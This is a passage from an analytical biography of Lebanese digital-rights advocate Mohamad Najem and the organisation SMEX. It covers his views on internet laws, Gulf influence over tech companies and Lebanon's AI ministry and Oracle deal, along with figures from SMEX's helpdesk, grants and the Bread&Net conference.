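Both biographies also say that Najem "graduated" from Stanford's Draper Hills Summer Fellows Program in 2019. *Stories of hope and resilience*, from Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law (CDDRL), lists him among that year's fellows. The programme is a short fellowship, not a degree, for people from business, government and non-profits who work on political and social change. Fellows spend three weeks living and taking classes on campus and visiting Silicon Valley companies, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Draper Hills 2019 Summer Fellows Reflect on Activism*. The 2018 class had 27 members, chosen from hundreds of applicants, according to CDDRL's *Draper Hills Summer Fellows Class 2018*.

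At an online panel held by the advocacy group Access Now around the tenth anniversary of the Arab uprisings, Najem said activists had turned to the internet because "normal activism is not working any more", Mashkoor reported in *How the Arab uprisings created a generation of tech-savvy protesters*. Najem also joined a webinar at the American University of Beirut on how people had used digital tools during Lebanon's October 2019 uprising, and spoke on a panel at re:publica about how European internet laws affect the rest of the world.

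On 28 April 2022, the Wilson Center's Middle East Program and its Science and Technology Innovation Program hosted a 90-minute discussion on how Arab activists use digital media and how governments work with technology companies to identify and silence them. Najem spoke alongside Abdelsalam Akkad, Sami Hourani and Malika Saada Saar. He called for a "peer-to-peer" community whose members would discuss problems openly, including ones governments would rather avoid, and help one another when they were in trouble, according to the Wilson Center's *Digital Activism in MENA* (2022).

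These were speaking invitations rather than awards, and the two biographies list no honours besides those from TIME and Stanford. Najem's only confirmed outside advisory post is his former seat on the Open Technology Fund's Advisory Council.

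## War, Gulf investment and artificial intelligence, 2022–2026

Najem explained his policy views most fully in his interview with Hannun on 31 July 2023. He was glad that Lebanon had few internet laws but complained that the United States had too few, positions that are partly inconsistent.

### Laws in Lebanon, Jordan and the United States

Najem told Hannun that Lebanon had few laws aimed at internet users, "which is not a bad thing, to be honest". He thought new regulation in the region usually closed civic space. He said that since the Arab uprisings, governments had used internet laws to attack free speech, control the press and expand surveillance.

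Najem gave Jordan as an example, saying its new cybercrime law was "copy/pasted from the UAE" and set harsh punishments for vague offences such as spreading fake news, inciting immorality, provoking strife and undermining national unity. Under Article 33, the public prosecutor could order a website to remove content and block the site if it refused. Najem mentioned fines of 20,000 and 50,000 dinars, which he called a lot of money for many Jordanians. The published interview converts these sums to $65 and $170, but at Jordan's pegged rate of about $1.41 to the dinar, they are roughly $28,000 and $70,500.

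By comparison, he said, Lebanon "has a lot of freedom". Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2022* gave Lebanon 51 points out of 100, or "Partly Free". The country did better on limits on content (22 of 35) than on violations of users' rights (18 of 40), so people could publish fairly widely but had weak protection from retaliation. Hezbollah supporters, for example, ran online harassment and defamation campaigns against the group's critics, which having few internet laws does not prevent.

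SMEX later studied three other countries, Egypt, Iraq and Tunisia, for *Fear as a Form of Governance* (2026). It interviewed or corresponded with 20 activists, journalists, lawyers and other experts, and reviewed the countries' laws and policies. The findings on Egypt and Tunisia support Najem. Egypt has the region's most centralised system of control, and SMEX wants it to repeal or amend its 2018 Cybercrime Law. In Tunisia, Decree-Law 54 of 2022 has become the main legal tool in President Kais Saied's digital crackdown. Vague terms such as "public order" and "family values" let the authorities decide afterwards what deserves punishment.

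Iraq's situation is closer to Lebanon's. Baghdad, the Kurdistan Regional Government and armed groups share power there, and the researchers found that this fragmentation left activists some room to work but little safety. The same qualification probably applies to Najem's point about Lebanon. SMEX urged the Iraqi government not to adopt a vague cybercrime law.

Najem wanted the United States to pass a federal privacy law like the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and he wanted it to protect users of American companies worldwide. He blamed the companies' lobbyists for the lack of one. He also wanted the law to settle whether these companies were publishers, technology companies or media organisations, since they controlled speech around the world.

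The demand for a privacy law is consistent with Najem's view of Arab legislation, because such a law limits what companies can do with people's data, while Jordan's law punishes people for what they publish. SMEX had also criticised Lebanon's e-transactions law for protecting personal data too weakly, so Najem did not oppose every new law in his own country.

The question about publishers is harder to reconcile with his worries about censorship. If American law made platforms liable for posts, as publishers are for what they publish, platforms would have a reason to remove more posts, including those from the Arab region. Najem also told Hannun that oppressive internet laws in democracies gave authoritarian governments "the thumbs up". An American law on online speech could do the same, and he did not explain how to avoid that.

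His wish for an American law with worldwide reach is also in tension with the theme of his 2022 re:publica panel, "Digital rights and colonialism". The session programme described the global effects of EU internet laws as largely negative so far, and included the question of how European advocates could be "global, not colonial". That November, Najem returned to the subject of foreign influence at Bread&Net, in a 90-minute session on geopolitics, rights and freedoms with Bissan Fakih and Lama Fakih. The programme notes give the sessions' topics but do not record what Najem argued.

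In a January 2026 article for SMEX, Najem recommended European law to Lebanon, calling for strong privacy laws and praising the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, the EU's rules for online platforms. SMEX qualified that advice in September in *Protecting Children from Social Media* (2026), a policy paper on proposals to ban children from social media. The paper warned that foreign models come from countries with independent oversight and stronger legal safeguards, and that copying them unchanged could create new risks to privacy and other rights. It also called for solid data protection laws. Najem's positions are most consistent if he favours regulation enforced by independent bodies but distrusts regulation enforced by prosecutors.

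### Gulf money

Najem's criticism of technology companies had also grown since the TIME profile, in which he objected to their regional offices in the UAE. He told Hannun that since 2014 the companies had moved further into the region and "normalized their presence with these regimes to make more profits". He said Saudi Arabia owned $1.9 billion in Twitter shares and $2.3 billion in Uber shares, and had held a seat on Uber's board. He also blamed the US government, which he said was pressing companies to invest in the Gulf to keep the business from Chinese rivals. He said this at times seemed to give them "a blank check".

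The shareholdings alone prove little. Elon Musk bought Twitter for about $44 billion in 2022, so a $1.9 billion stake would be around 4 percent of the company. Najem's one example of a changed policy was Snapchat, which he said was changing its rules to promote only good images of the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman. MERIP's footnote to this claim cites a Guardian article whose headline describes a Saudi warning to Snapchat users that insulting the regime is a crime. Such a threat is serious, but it is different from a company rewriting its policies to please an investor.

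His argument is more convincing as one about business incentives. A company that wants Gulf customers and capital has a reason to avoid offending Gulf governments, whoever owns its shares. Najem said his efforts to involve the companies in SMEX's work were failing because they "care more about making money". SMEX later studied the companies' cloud computing business in the Gulf, a more direct form of dependence because a government has more power over a data centre on its territory than over a company in which it owns a few percent. It published a policy brief on the human rights risks of that business in March 2025.

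Najem was even more pessimistic about surveillance. Reporters had exposed how governments used Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, but he expected the revelations to lead to more spying because the governments had faced no consequences. He still called himself optimistic. He also wanted activists to organise across borders, and said SMEX was starting to work with people in Turkey, Pakistan and Iran.

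### Artificial intelligence

In 2023, Najem told Hannun that AI was "something that we are still discovering". He said many people were promoting the subject because it was "an agenda coming from the West", and he wanted SMEX's coverage to differ from the Western narrative. He expected AI to bring some threats to the region but did not name any. He planned to discuss at Bread&Net which AI tools the region's governments were using and would adopt.

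On 9 September 2025 Lebanon's cabinet approved a draft law to create a full ministry for information technology and AI. Najem objected that technology could help a country only once it had basics such as electricity, roads and public health, according to L'Orient Today's *The formation of Lebanon's new AI ministry has the tech community divided* (2025). "We are light years behind on technology," he said, and he thought the money could be better spent elsewhere. Fadi Bizri, who runs the coding bootcamp SE Factory, agreed. Nicolas Farhat of the start-up incubator Berytech welcomed the ministry, partly because it could prioritise fibre optics and 5G. Farhat's point is a fair answer to Najem, since some of the missing basics are digital, though a new ministry cannot do much about roads or hospitals.

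In a January 2026 article for SMEX, Najem attacked an agreement that the American software company Oracle had signed with the technology minister, Kamal Shehadeh, on 8 December 2025. Oracle would give 50,000 Lebanese people free training in cloud computing, AI and machine learning over five years. Shehadeh said the deal was limited to training and gave Oracle no access to public data.

Najem objected, writing that most of Oracle's training covers its own products, so Lebanon would probably end up running public services on them. It would then depend on Oracle for updates and maintenance it could hardly afford, and its systems would be subject to American law. He added that nobody could really protect data created and stored in Oracle's software.

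The warning about dependence is plausible, because free training is a common way to win future customers. *Oracle, Israel, and Lebanon's data* (The New Arab, 2026) also warned that the deal risked deepening Lebanon's dependency. Najem's claim about data is weaker, because it assumes that the state will move its data to Oracle, which a training course does not require. He also quoted the old line that people who don't pay are the product, which describes advertising businesses better than a company that makes its money selling software to institutions. The agreement's text was undisclosed, so neither Najem nor Shehadeh could point readers to its terms.

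In *Lebanon does not need an AI ministry, it needs digital governance*, a 2026 opinion piece for L'Orient Today, Najem asked what problem the ministry was trying to solve. The newspaper identified Najem as SMEX's executive director, so Najem still held the post that year. Shehadeh answered the ministry's critics in an interview for L'Orient Today's *Lebanon's AI Ministry*. Libnanews' *Ministère de l'IA* (2026) reported that the bill was due back in a parliamentary committee on 9 November 2026 and that the ministry's powers and resources still had to be specified. Libnanews' *IA au Liban* (2026) reported that the Oracle programme was still part of the government's plans later that month.

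SMEX has taken a harder line than Najem did on Oracle. In December 2025 SMEX recommended that technology companies stop selling AI services to governments. It had told a UN expert on counterterrorism that using AI in the region was too dangerous for now, because the tools sometimes fail and repressive governments use them. Its main concerns were Israel's use of AI to choose targets in Gaza and the UAE's surveillance of dissidents.

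Najem's staff argue much as he does on Lebanese policy. In *Internet Governance Forum 2026*, a report on a meeting in Beirut on 6 and 7 October, SMEX asked how Lebanon could rush to draft AI laws before enforcing its laws on personal data and access to information. At the meeting, Abed Kataya, SMEX's media programme manager, called for compulsory public consultation before the state adopts any digital law. SMEX supports some uses of AI, and announced a hackathon for 8 and 9 October at which participants would build local AI tools for internet governance.

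### The Digital Safety Helpdesk in wartime

SMEX's Digital Safety Helpdesk takes requests from people facing hacked or suspended accounts, wrongful takedowns and other online threats. Its staff give security advice and take some cases directly to the platforms. In July 2023 Najem said the Helpdesk received about 60 requests a month. It handled 1,517 cases in 2024, or about 126 a month, according to SMEX's *Annual Activity Report 2024* (2025).

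War accounts for the increase. SMEX linked 708 of the cases to Gaza and 53 to Lebanon, where a full-scale war began in September 2024. Without those cases, the Helpdesk would have had about 63 cases a month, almost the same as in 2023. Three quarters of all cases concerned Instagram or Facebook, so the service depends heavily on how well one company, Meta, responds.

Staff took 578 cases to social media companies. They closed 1,314 cases but fully resolved only 565 (43 percent) of them. The success rate for war-related cases was about 51 percent. 87 percent of users gave the service the top rating, perhaps because they valued the help even when the platform did not act. By late 2025 SMEX had reported a total of 3,381 requests, including 900 from activists and 729 from journalists.

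SMEX also set up a Digital Forensics Lab to examine phones and other devices for spyware. It took 27 cases in 2024 and found spyware, a compromised system or other suspicious activity in ten of them. Thirteen were negative, and four were inconclusive or still under review.

SMEX did much of its advocacy that year through the MENA Alliance for Digital Rights, a network of 20 groups. The alliance's members sent submissions to Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's moderation. The board found that Meta's treatment of the Arabic word "shaheed", usually translated as "martyr", restricted speech disproportionately. It also ruled that the phrase "from the river to the sea" is not inherently hate speech. SMEX says the second decision quoted its submission, which is good evidence that the board took its arguments seriously. But SMEX overstated the outcome when it wrote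 of "forcing" platforms to reinstate both expressions, since the board's finding on "shaheed" was an advisory opinion.

SMEX's own publications reached a much smaller audience. Its website averaged 2,830 visitors a month in 2024. It published 91 articles that year, or about eight a month. Najem had said in 2023 that the aim was 15 a month, though he may have been counting translations. Some staff had lost their homes and others had to flee theirs.

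### Funding and staff

SMEX now gives grants as well as applying for them. In 2024 it supported 25 projects in eight countries through two funds, one for digital rights and one for online information on sexual and reproductive health. Grants ranged from $9,000 to $50,000. The annual report gives the total as over $600,000 in one place and over $500,000 in another. Since most of the health projects were due to run through 2025, the higher figure may include money that SMEX had promised but not yet paid.

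The report does not give SMEX's income, donors or staff size, so it is hard to judge how secure the organisation is. SMEX's research on Egypt, Iraq and Tunisia describes a funding crisis among similar groups, caused by the 2025 cuts to US foreign aid, which abruptly ended projects across the region. When SMEX relaunched its Digital Rights Fund for 2026, it said that war was disrupting the team's work. In March 2026 SMEX reported that Israel had displaced more than half a million people in Lebanon, and on 1 April it asked the public for donations to help keep people there connected.

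The annual report discloses more about a smaller programme, a ten-month fellowship for researchers. Some fellows praised their mentors, while others said the mentoring was disconnected or lacked substance. SMEX responded with plans for a proper induction, a training curriculum and better matching of mentors to fellows.

### Bread&Net

According to his biographies, Najem organised Bread&Net, the region's first unconference on technology and human rights. Participants at an unconference propose and run most of the sessions. SMEX held the first Bread&Net in 2018. Najem told Hannun that the one planned for November 2023 would be the sixth in six years, which implies that it was held every year from 2018 to 2022.

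He expected the 2023 meeting to have around 80 sessions over three days, but the Gaza war began that October and the meeting probably did not go ahead. The next edition for which SMEX has reported results took place online in May 2024. SMEX said it had cancelled the in-person event in solidarity with Gaza and Lebanon. The online meeting drew 283 people to 13 sessions on topics such as spyware, internet shutdowns and content moderation.

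Bread&Net returned to Beirut in October 2025. Bread&Net (2026) puts attendance at 620 people from 39 countries, higher than SMEX's first figure. The event's site also lists more than 3,400 participants and 500 sessions over "7 years". If that means seven editions up to 2025, one year is missing, probably 2023, but it may mean the seven years from 2018 to 2025.

SMEX planned to hold the 2026 edition in Beirut from 14 to 16 October, under the theme "Realities Reimagined". It also planned a second hackathon for the weekend before, on ways to communicate securely when a government shuts down the internet or seizes a device.
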